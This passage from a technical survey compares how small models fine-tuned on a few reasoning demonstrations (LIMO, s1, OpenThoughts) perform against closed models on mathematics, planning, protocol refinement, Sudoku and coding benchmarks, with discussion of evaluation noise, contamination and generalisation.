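*A*(*n*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

so that each doubling of the number of examples *n* adds *b* points. In LIMO, *b* is 5.8 on AIME 2024 between 400 and 800 examples and about 4.8 between 800 and 2,000. In OpenThoughts it is about 4.1 between 100,000 and 1.2 million. These are rough estimates from different students and a noisy test, but they suggest that neither group had reached a point where data stopped helping. The cost of each further gain rises steeply, though. Five more points take 400 extra examples at the start of LIMO's curve and something like 100,000 or more at the start of the range in OpenThoughts.

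A small set of demonstrations gives the most improvement per example, while a large set gives the highest score. A developer training a 32-billion-parameter model to meet a modest target can reasonably stop at a thousand demonstrations, but one who needs a 7-billion-parameter model to do well on hard problems will probably need more.

### Do the examples elicit ability or teach it?

Ye and colleagues explain their result with what they call the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis. They argue that if a model learned enough mathematics in pre-training, a few demonstrations of how to work through a problem are enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning. The number of examples needed would then depend on what the model already knows and how well the examples show the process, rather than on the difficulty of the task. Muennighoff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for s1.

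The best evidence comes from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but poorer pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, it scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for the newer model. The examples clearly don't contain everything a model needs to do well on these tests. It is less certain that the rest comes from pre-training, because both models had also gone through post-training before the experiment, and the newer one may have learned from better worked solutions then.

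The results for different model sizes also fit the hypothesis, since larger models retain more of their training data. But a simpler explanation fits the results equally well: larger models learn more from any set of examples.

Neither comparison shows that the student had the ability before fine-tuning. A more direct test is to let the original student try each problem many times. If it occasionally succeeds, fine-tuning has only made an existing ability reliable, as the results of Li, Cao and colleagues suggested. If it fails thousands of times and the fine-tuned student succeeds, fine-tuning has probably taught the student something new.

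Muennighoff and colleagues had the original student answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still scored well below s1. A majority vote can discard a correct answer that turns up in only five of the 64 attempts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the student could already find the correct answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it treats the s1 result as revealing that the capability is latent in the pre-trained weights.

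Later studies disagree on whether fine-tuning gives a model new ability, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). One study substantially improved a model's reasoning with only ten examples whose content had errors deliberately added, which suggests that the model was copying a format. Others found that fine-tuning lets a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts, which suggests new ability.

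OpenThoughts also gives some support to the second view. Its 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts out weaker in mathematics, from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024. Li, Cao and colleagues had found that a much smaller set barely helped a Llama model of this size. Elicitation plausibly explains the jump that a strong student makes after the first few hundred examples, but it does not explain well why gains continue beyond 100,000.

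### What a count of examples leaves out

LIMO's 800 examples are what remained after the last step of its selection. The 2,125 problems retained before that step took 68,000 trial solutions (2,125 × 32), or 85 for every example in the final set, before the teachers' solutions were ranked. This total excludes the 32 attempts at each problem that the second filter rejected, as well as the first filter, which needed at least one attempt at each of tens of millions of problems.

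The same is true of s1. Gemini wrote an average of about 3,600 tokens of reasoning per question, or roughly 210 million in total, and about 2% of them ended up in the training set. Two Qwen models also had to attempt more than 50,000 questions each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, marked their answers.

Both projects published their examples, so anyone can download them and train a similar student model without repeating the selection. The low count fairly describes what that person needs, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to do the same in a new field, such as planning or tax rules, because they must first find out which thousand problems to use.

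Examples also differ in content. The table compares the three training sets. The token count for LIMO is an upper limit, because no solution exceeded 16,384 tokens. The OpenThoughts count is an estimate based on the average length that Guha and colleagues measured in a sample of 12,000 traces.

| | LIMO | s1 | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 7 billion |
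| Examples | 800 | 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| Different problems | 800 | 1,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tokens in the training set | at most 13 million | 4.7 million | about 14 billion |
| Passes through the set | 15 | 5 | 5 |

OpenThoughts has far fewer problems than examples because its teacher model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Guha and colleagues found that using several solutions per problem worked about as well as using more problems with one solution each. Their set has 75 times as many problems as s1's and about 3,000 times as many tokens.

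The number of tokens can matter a great deal even when the number of examples stays the same. Guha and colleagues trained one student model on 12,000 traces that averaged 11,600 tokens and another on the same traces with the self-reflection removed, which cut the average to about 330 tokens. The first student averaged 51.4% on four tests and the second 26.3%. Part of the gap must come from the missing corrections and changes of approach, but the second student also had only one thirty-fifth as much text to learn from.

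Some of LIMO's improvement from 57.5% to 69.6% may come from longer training. Every student in that experiment made 15 passes through its examples in batches of 64, so training on 400 examples meant about 94 parameter updates and training on 2,000 meant about 470. Guha and colleagues adjusted for this by using 13 passes for sets under 1,000 examples and five for the largest.

### Noise, marking and contamination

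If one treats the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as a random draw from a large pool of similar problems, the standard error of a score *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/30)

LIMO's score of 63.3% has a standard error of 8.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 81%. Ye and colleagues averaged four attempts at each problem, and Guha and colleagues averaged ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual answers, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

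LIMO's main result is much larger than the sampling error. The rise from 16.5% to 63.3% amounts to 14 problems, about four times the standard error of the difference, and the rise on MATH500, which has 500 problems, is just as clear. The differences between 800, 1,200 and 2,000 examples are much less certain, since the largest is about two problems. The estimates of gain per doubling are similarly uncertain.

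Scores also depend on how researchers run and mark the tests. Before further training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 in LIMO and 26.7% in s1. LIMO's gain would be 37 points instead of 47 if measured from s1's figure. Muennighoff and colleagues found that changing the batch size could alter their results even with the same random seed, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. In OpenThoughts, one model scored 55.0% on MATH500 with one program for extracting answers and 82.2% with another.

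These differences matter most for LIMO's claim that 800 examples beat 114,000. When Ye and colleagues trained their student model on an earlier OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples, it averaged 70.4% on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. LIMO averaged 85.1%. But the OpenThoughts team reports an average of 83.7% on the same three tests for its own 32-billion-parameter model trained on that set. This reduces LIMO's lead from 15 points to about one, presumably because the two teams trained or tested differently. It is still remarkable that 800 examples come so close to 114,000, but the OpenThoughts result casts doubt on the claim that they do much better.

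Contamination is harder to assess. The student model's pre-training data may have included the AIME 2024 problems and their solutions, because they were public months before Qwen2.5 came out. Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their training examples and the tests, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed any overlap they found. Neither check covers the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

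AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so the model can't have seen its problems in pre-training. The first version of LIMO scored 44.6% on it, compared with 56.3% on AIME 2024 in the same table, and the version of s1 trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 50.0%, down from 56.7%. Prior exposure to the 2024 problems could explain these drops, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder, since OpenAI's o3-mini at its lowest effort setting fell too, from 56.3% to 42.1%. Either way, students trained on about a thousand demonstrations solved nearly half of the 2025 problems, so memorised answers don't explain most of the effect.

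### Small training sets in 2026

All these scores are out of date as a measure of what small models can do. The students and o1-preview date from 2024, and o3-mini had reached 83.8% on AIME 2024 by early 2025. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter student, trained with on-policy distillation, also beat LIMO and s1 on that test. The relation between data, model size and improvement may well hold for longer.

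The October 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues broadly supports the case for small sets. It concludes that the quality and structure of the examples matter more than their number, and that adding examples can even lower performance. However, it also reports that weak students often struggle to learn from long traces, and may do better with shorter ones or with solutions from a smaller teacher. It also cites two 2026 studies which found that stopping after too few passes can seriously reduce performance, so a small set doesn't necessarily mean a short training run.

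Yu and colleagues warn that many of the comparisons behind such conclusions are confounded. For instance, longer traces also differ from shorter ones in reasoning structure, number of training tokens and often the teacher model. The warning applies equally to LIMO's quality grades and to later work.

Developers in 2026 tend to use fine-tuning to prepare a student model for reinforcement learning, as Sun and Meel did, so they need only enough demonstrations for the student to start earning rewards. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that a student from early in fine-tuning can be a better starting point than one trained until its score peaks, possibly because the earlier one still tries a wider range of approaches.

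Careful selection can also reduce the number of problems needed for reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes an experiment called LIMR, which selected problems whose rewards during training tracked the student's overall progress. Training on the 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. The method improved the smaller models in the experiment, the kind that benefit least from very small sets of demonstrations.

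## On which structured reasoning tasks do small open models match closed ones?

Small open models have matched or beaten closed models on logic puzzles, planning problems, communication protocols and Sudoku. But researchers had trained the small models for these tasks, and often given them extra software, while using the closed models unmodified. Closed models are still ahead at writing test cases for software and far ahead at planning from pictures.

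### Planning with a solver

In SAT-RL, the small model that beat Claude Sonnet 5 on logic puzzles used a solver to search for answers. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to planning.

A planning problem is to find a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to translate an English description of such a problem into PDDL, a formal language used by planning programs. For example, "The package is at the depot" becomes a fact such as `(at package1 depot)`. Fast Downward, a standard planner, then searches for a plan. If it can't parse the specification or finds no plan, the model receives the error report and tries to repair the specification, up to five times. A typical mistake is to leave out the road between two places, so that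 the planner can parse the specification but the truck can't move.

The table shows the planner success rate in three domains. Logistics is about delivering packages and Zenotravel about moving passengers by air. Blocksworld is about stacking blocks, and the version used here disguises the names of the actions. All the models except the fine-tuned one had to write out the actions without a planner.

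| Model | Logistics | Zenotravel | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned, with planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6 (closed) | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 56.8% | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 (open) | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |

Jiang and colleagues caution that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it sets one complete pipeline against another. Let *s*(model, tool) be a model's success rate with a given tool. The small model's lead is then the sum of two differences:

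[*s*(small, planner) − *s*(closed, planner)] + [*s*(closed, planner) − *s*(closed, alone)]

The first bracket compares the models, and the second is how much a planner would help the closed one. The experiment measures only their sum, which is 35.7 points for GPT-5.2 on Logistics. If GPT-5.2 reached 90% with a planner, the first bracket would be −12 points, and the small model would be worse.

The effect of fine-tuning is easier to isolate on a broader test covering 13 domains. The planner solved 9.7% of the readable specifications from the original Llama model and 80.1% of those from the fine-tuned one. Error reports added less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 24.8% to 77.2%. But the same training recipe lowered gpt-oss-20b's rate from 37.5% to 29.7%, and error reports only brought it back to 37.6%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the recipe doesn't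 suit every model family.

The test is also easier than real use. A program wrote the English descriptions from fixed templates that restate the facts in the formal specification, so the student could learn to reverse the templates. A hurried email from a warehouse manager would be harder to translate. The test also counts a specification as a success if the planner can solve it, even if it doesn't match the problem in the description. The fine-tuned model's specifications overlapped with the correct ones by 82.8% on average.

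### Communication protocols

Programs that exchange messages need a protocol, a set of rules for who sends what and when. A faulty change to a protocol can cause a deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. Suppose a server collects an update from client P, then one from client Q, and then sends out a combined result. If Q's update may arrive first, an engineer might want a version that accepts it before P's. This version is a safe refinement, because it can replace the original without causing a deadlock. A version that ignores Q's updates is not safe if Q still sends them.

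No algorithm can decide in every case whether one protocol safely refines another. In *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026) therefore built Syntropy, in which a language model proposes refinements and a checker rejects any it can't confirm is safe. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 10,800 pairs of protocols and refinements, most of them generated by a program.

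On a test set of 100 protocols, all five fine-tuned models produced at least one refinement for every protocol. GPT-5.5 did so for 18% of the protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, for 4%. The checker accepted 99.3% of the GPT-5.5 refinements that followed the notation, about the same as for the best fine-tuned models, but GPT-5.5 tended to produce them only for the simpler protocols.

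GPT-5.5's low coverage probably has little to do with reasoning. Every protocol is a valid refinement of itself, and the prompt listed this as an option, so a model could have covered the whole benchmark by copying its input. More likely causes are the unusual notation, the default settings, and a prompt that GPT-5.5, unlike the small models, had not trained on. A few worked examples in the prompt might have raised its coverage considerably.

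Syntropy also helps the small models during generation. It considers several possible next tokens at each step, discards those that can't lead to a valid refinement, and runs a full check on each finished candidate. With this help, the checker accepted 99.2% of the well-formed refinements from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 60.4% without it. Part of the high acceptance rate is due to using the same kind of checker to both filter and grade the refinements. Fine-tuning still made much of the difference. Without the filter, the acceptance rate rose from 9.7% before any training to 31.2% after training on 602 pairs and 60.4% after training on all 10,800.

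### Sudoku, mazes and other grids

The smallest model to beat closed models on a reasoning task is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung and described in *Less is More* (2025). It has at most 7 million parameters on most of its tasks, several thousand times fewer than a 27-billion-parameter language model. Unlike a language model, it reads a grid and outputs a completed grid without writing any text.

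The model keeps a current answer *y* and a set of working numbers *z*. It updates *z* six times using the puzzle, *y* and the old *z*, then uses *z* to revise *y*. It repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. During training, the developer compares *y* with the correct solution after every round, so the model learns to improve an imperfect answer. A network of 27 million parameters that answered in a single pass solved none of the hard Sudoku puzzles.

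The Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4% of these puzzles after training on 1,000 of them, and a version with a slightly different design solved 85.3% of a set of large mazes. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero on both. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples, the model scored 44.6%, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.7% for Grok-4. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 7.8% and Grok-4 scored 16.0%. The work won first prize for a paper in the 2025 ARC competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

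The model trained on more than the 1,000 original puzzles, because the developer also made 1,000 shuffled versions of each one, for instance by swapping digits in a way that keeps the Sudoku valid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes the model's strong results to combining it with such variations, correction after every round, and voting among many answers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites an analysis that traced the ARC-AGI scores of the model's predecessor mainly to repeated revision of the answer. The model's small size may also help when data is scarce. Doubling the number of layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation similar, lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting.

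The language models' zero scores are weak evidence of how useful they are for Sudoku. The models had to write out the solution as text, where one wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong. A model that can run code could instead write a short search program, and ordinary Sudoku programs solve such puzzles easily.

### Programming

Small open models can come close to closed ones at writing short mathematical programs without special training. In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) gave eleven models 2,329 descriptions of rules about mathematical objects such as permutations and graphs, with up to five examples each. The models had to write a program that applied each rule to new objects. The open model gpt-oss-20b got 51.3% of the new cases right, compared with 52.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was larger when counting only programs that were right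 in every case (43.8% compared with 49.3%). Dan chose relatively cheap closed models, so the results don't show how gpt-oss-20b compares with the best ones.

Repairing real software takes many more steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. A coding agent must find the relevant files, edit them and pass the project's tests. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Qwen3-32B for this work on demonstrations from GLM-4.6, a larger open model. Training raised its score from 24.4% to 49.5% with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and the trained model reached 54.2% with 64,000.

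Their method of making demonstrations needs no test suite. The teacher receives a vague instruction to fix something near a randomly chosen function, makes a change, and writes a description of it. It then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of changed lines in the first and second attempts, the score for the second attempt is

*r* = |*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂| / |*P*₁|

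Training on attempts that reproduced none of the original change (*r* = 0) worked as well as training on perfect reproductions, at least up to about 7,400 examples.

Shen and colleagues also trained separate students, each on 8,000 demonstrations from a single project. On Django, a web framework, the student solved 52.2% of the problems and its teacher, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, solved 51.2%. The student for a second project also scored slightly higher than the teacher, but the student for a third scored lower, 37.1% to 43.5%. Some demonstrations came from versions of the projects later than some test problems, so the students may have seen code in which those problems were already fixed.

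Shen and colleagues argue that a small model trained on an organisation's own code can outperform frontier systems on that code. Their benchmark tables compare SERA only with other open models, so this remains a prediction. Two other studies of small agents also lack a comparison with closed models. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on synthetic tasks such as using software tools and talking to customers. It averaged 46.3% on tests of such work, compared with 36.0% for Qwen3-32B and 49.7% for its teacher, an open model with 235 billion parameters. Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Without Data*, describe a commercial platform from their company, Distil Labs, that turns 10 to 50 examples of a task into about 10,000 synthetic ones. A 3-billion-parameter student matched or beat its teacher, an open model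 with 70 billion parameters, on nine of ten narrow tasks.

### Where closed models stayed ahead

Writing test cases looks like a good task for a small model, because the format is fixed and companies have plenty of examples. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,583 real software requirements, each with a test case written by a person. The models had to turn a requirement into a named test with a list of steps. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including coverage of the requirement, clarity and invented content.

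| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Ministral-8B (open) | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (closed) | 72.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (closed) | 74.1 | 79.7 |

In Moradi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning both open and closed models left the gap between the best of each almost unchanged. The best closed model led the best open one by 8.3 points before fine-tuning and 8.4 points after. Moradi and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned Ministral-8B came close to the original GPT-4.1, trailing it by 2.8 points, but OpenAI's models can also be fine-tuned through a paid service.

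Moradi and colleagues gave the open models an advantage by reporting the best of 12 training configurations for each, while using default settings for the closed ones. But they trained the open models with a learning rate 200 times lower than Syntropy's, which may have limited the models' improvement. The judge may also score the closed models' style more highly, because it comes from the same company.

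*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a much larger gap. It tested whether models understand pictures of mazes, knots, fences and pipes, and whether they can act on what they see. In the planning tasks, the model sees a picture, makes a move, and receives a new picture, until it solves the puzzle or runs out of moves. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on planning. None of the six open-weight models, including one with 397 billion parameters, scored above 1%. A program making random legal moves scored 0.5%. People solved nearly all the easier puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of those and 17.7% of the hard ones.

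Ge and colleagues examined 35 failed attempts by the open model InternVL3.5-241B at a rope puzzle and found that every response had been cut off before it was complete, so not all the open models' failures were failures of planning. A larger token budget might have helped, but it would hardly have closed a gap of nearly 50 points.

Ge and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the easier puzzles. They first fine-tuned it on answers without reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. The first five tasks in the table are questions about a picture, and the last four require a sequence of moves.

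| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether loops are knotted or linked | 11.2% | 79.6% |
| Work out which sheep can escape through gaps in fences | 9.4% | 58.2% |
| Read the order of beads on a twisted string | 9.3% | 53.0% |
| Choose the two parts that make up an object | 32.1% | 53.4% |
| Find which points in a maze are connected | 9.2% | 13.5% |
| Move ropes until none cross | 0.8% | 17.4% |
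| Rearrange blocks using one empty space | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Separate colours with a single line | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Rotate pipes until all are connected | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training raised the small model's average score from 14.2% to 51.5% on the questions but only from 0.2% to 6.3% on planning. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's overall scores, which include the hard puzzles. The small model also had to give all its moves after seeing only the first picture, whereas GPT-6 Astra could look again after each move. This difference makes the small model's planning results look worse than they would under equal conditions.

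### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a current closed model, because a result can go out of date within months. On MindTopo's planning tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 8.0%, GPT-5.6-Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%, so a small model that beat GPT-5.5 by 20 points would still lose to GPT-6 Astra by more than 20. The choice among closed models of similar age also matters. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of the disguised Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%.

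For a fair comparison, open and closed models also need the same tools and enough tokens. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the open coding model Devstral-Small-2 scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 68.0% with 256,000. Output limits can distort results even more, by making a model look less capable than it is. In Dan's experiment, 46% of gpt-oss-20b's replies were empty when the limit was 1,600 tokens, because the model had used them all on reasoning before it wrote any code. GPT-5.4-mini had the same problem, and a second run with a higher limit recovered 567 programs from 671 unanswered tasks.

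Finally, both models should have similar preparation. If researchers fine-tune the small model, they should also fine-tune the closed one where its developer allows this, and otherwise give it a carefully written prompt with worked examples. This matters because, in the test-case results, the closed model's lead was three times as large once both models had been fine-tuned.

The next table lists the main comparisons, roughly from most to least fair. For planning from text, it uses the Logistics results and the better of the two recent closed models.

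| Task | Small open model | Training data for the task | Closed model | Small vs closed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from pictures | Ministral-3-14B | none | GPT-6 Astra | 0.6% vs 49.8% | Sept. 2026 |
| Writing test cases | Ministral-8B | 2,583 human-written examples | GPT-4.1-mini, also fine-tuned | 71.3 vs 79.7 points | 2026 |
| Short mathematical programs | gpt-oss-20b | none | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.3% vs 56.0% | 2026 |
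| Logic puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,260 solver-made demonstrations, then 1,575 puzzles | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.2% vs 93.0% | Oct. 2026 |
| Planning from text | Llama 3.1-8B with planner | drawn from about 460,000 program-made pairs | Claude 4.6 without planner | 78.0% vs 56.1% | June 2026 |
| Refining protocols (coverage) | five models, 7–32 billion | 10,800 pairs | GPT-5.5 | 100% vs 18% | July 2026 |
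| Hard Sudoku | Tiny Recursive Model, 5 million | 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled 1,000 ways | o3-mini | 87.4% vs 0% | Oct. 2025 |
| Repairing software | SERA, 32 billion | drawn from about 72,000 demonstrations | none | 54.2% vs no score | Jan. 2026 |

No comparison in the table meets all the conditions. MindTopo tested a leading closed model and gave every model the same puzzles, but its main comparison included no small model trained for the task. The test-case study trained both the small and closed models, but its closed models were from 2025. Dan's models all had the same prompts and no tools, but their token limits differed and the closed ones were mid-range. In the logic, planning and protocol experiments, only the small models were trained for the task. The planning and protocol experiments also gave the small models software that the closed models lacked.

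The small models lost all three of the fairest comparisons and won the four below them. Unequal treatment surely explains part of this pattern. But in two of the three losses, the small model had not been trained for the task, so those losses don't count against the claim that training on demonstrations can make a small model match a closed one. Only the test-case study tested that claim directly with both models trained, and the closed model won.

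Unequal comparisons can still help someone choose a system. A company that needs delivery plans can reasonably prefer an 8-billion-parameter model with a planner to GPT-5.2 without one. It should also try GPT-5.2 with the planner, since that takes little extra work.

### Which tasks favour small models

A small model is most likely to match a larger one when another program can do the hard search. The small model then only has to translate the problem correctly, so the larger model's skill at long chains of reasoning matters much less. This was the case for the logic puzzles and for planning from text.

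Unfamiliar notation also helps small models match closed ones, if a program can generate thousands of correct examples in it. Closed models get little practice with protocol notation in general training, while a small model can learn it from demonstrations in an hour or less. The small model may lose this advantage if the closed model can learn the notation from a better prompt.

Tasks in which each move limits the later ones are less promising. After training, Qwen3-VL-2B could recognise a knot but could not connect a set of pipes, where every rotation has to fit the whole board. The far smaller Tiny Recursive Model solves Sudoku and mazes, which also have constraints across the whole grid, so small size alone can't explain the failure. The Tiny Recursive Model can revise its entire answer many times, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B had to list all its moves at the start. A small model may manage such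 tasks if it can check and correct its work, but the evidence comes from very different puzzles.

Small open models seem least likely to match closed ones on tasks where quality depends on judgement and no program can check the answer. Writing a good test case, for example, requires guessing what a requirement's author meant and what might go wrong. After fine-tuning, Ministral-8B scored 90 out of 100 for structure but only 55 for covering the necessary information. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for structure and 69 for coverage.

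## Does the skill carry over to tasks outside the demonstrations?

Student models usually do well on new problems of the kind they trained on, but they often fail when those problems get larger or a rule changes. Training on long mathematical traces can also improve their performance in coding and science, but only if the traces are good, the training lasts long enough, and the student is fairly strong to begin with.

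For a student trained on four-seat puzzles like the one about Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, a developer could test for carry-over with:

- new problems of the same kind, such as four other people with other rules
- the same problems reworded or enlarged, such as four cars in a row of parking spaces, or ten people instead of four
- new kinds of problem, such as a programming exercise

Most of the comparisons with closed models in the previous section used only new problems of the same kind. A student can solve those with a method that works for four seats but not for more.

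### Imitation in 2023

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on ChatGPT's answers did not improve their results on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes made them worse. Many developers believed at the time that such training could help open models catch up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of which users had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, despite the lack of improvement on the tests.

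The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too 81% of the time, up from 13%. The student's answers sounded authoritative 98% of the time, up from 57%.

Narrow imitation worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 20% before imitation training, 15% after training on the broad collection, and 27% after training on about 6,000 synthetic questions like those in the test. ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31%. So even in 2023, distillation could bring a student close to its teacher on the kind of question the demonstrations covered.

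Demonstrations have improved since then. ChatGPT's conversations contained polished answers but no record of how the model reached them, and nobody checked whether they were right. Newer demonstrations include reasoning traces, and verifiers check the answers. Researchers also now grade answers automatically, so a confident tone earns no credit. But the student models are much stronger too, so better demonstrations can't fully explain the later results.

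### Planners that fail on larger problems

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (June 2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf tested whether students that plan well also keep track of the situation they are planning in. They fine-tuned Google's open model gemma2-9b-instruct on Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain. The student had to write out all the actions itself, whereas the student of Jiang and colleagues left the search to a planner. The training problems had three to five blocks. On 166 new problems of the same size, students trained on plain lists of actions reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time.

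To see what the students tracked, Emami and colleagues used linear probes. While a model processes text, it computes a long list of internal numbers, *h*, for each token. A probe tries to read a fact from them, such as whether one block is on another, with the formula

*p*(fact is true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *w* is a list of weights fitted to labelled examples and σ turns any number into a probability. A probe that works on new plans shows that the information is there in a simple form, though not that the model uses it.

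Over 90% of the possible next actions in these problems are invalid, so a probe that always answered "invalid" would be over 90% accurate. Emami and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and *R* is the share of positive cases it finds. A probe that always answered "invalid" would score zero because it would find no positive cases.

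Probes for whether an action was valid scored close to 1, the maximum. A probe also detected whether the robot arm was empty, but probes for which block was on which did poorly. The students seemed to track only part of the state. Some of the difference may be due to the data, since the arm was empty about half the time, while any particular pair of blocks was rarely stacked.

The students then tried problems with six to ten blocks. The table shows how often they reached the goal for each source of training plans.

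| Training plans | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a planner | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Random moves, no returning to earlier positions | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Random moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The error rate per step must have risen sharply, because longer plans alone can't explain this drop. A student that completes 99% of its plans should still complete about 98% of plans twice as long (0.99²) if its error rate per step stays the same. The exact figures are uncertain because the larger problems came from a different benchmark and the results varied widely between training runs.

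Learning the rules better didn't prevent the failure. In 80% of the Blocksworld test plans, the student trained on random moves gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The student trained on the planner's plans did so in only 9%, yet it did better on problems with extra blocks. Probes for valid actions also stayed accurate on the larger problems for all the students. A planner has to choose valid moves that lead toward the goal, and random moves are poor examples of that.

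### When a rule changes

Changing a rule tests whether the student follows the problem as stated or repeats a familiar solution. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) used a card game in which the player must make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, 2, 3 and 4, one solution under the training rule is 10 + 2 + 3 × 4. Under the new rule the same pattern gives 26, but 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) gives 24.

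They also trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". The table shows text-only results for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under the changed rules. The card game is scored by games solved, and navigation by correct steps.

| Task | Starting point | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
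| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

These results made the paper's title a popular slogan, but they support a narrower claim. Reinforcement learning improved the card game score by only 3.5 points. In navigation, the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing among a few directions would, so it was probably still answering with compass points. That is a failure to follow the new instructions, but it gives little evidence about the model's ability to work out directions. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already been given some fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise its output format.

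*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, looks for the cause in the training examples and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

### From mathematics to code and science

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues tested the slogan with long reasoning traces, which Chu and colleagues hadn't used. They fine-tuned models that had only been pre-trained, so that earlier post-training wouldn't affect the results. The demonstrations were 20,480 mathematics problems with checked solutions from the open model Qwen3-32B. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores during training, averaged over three runs. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

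| Training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

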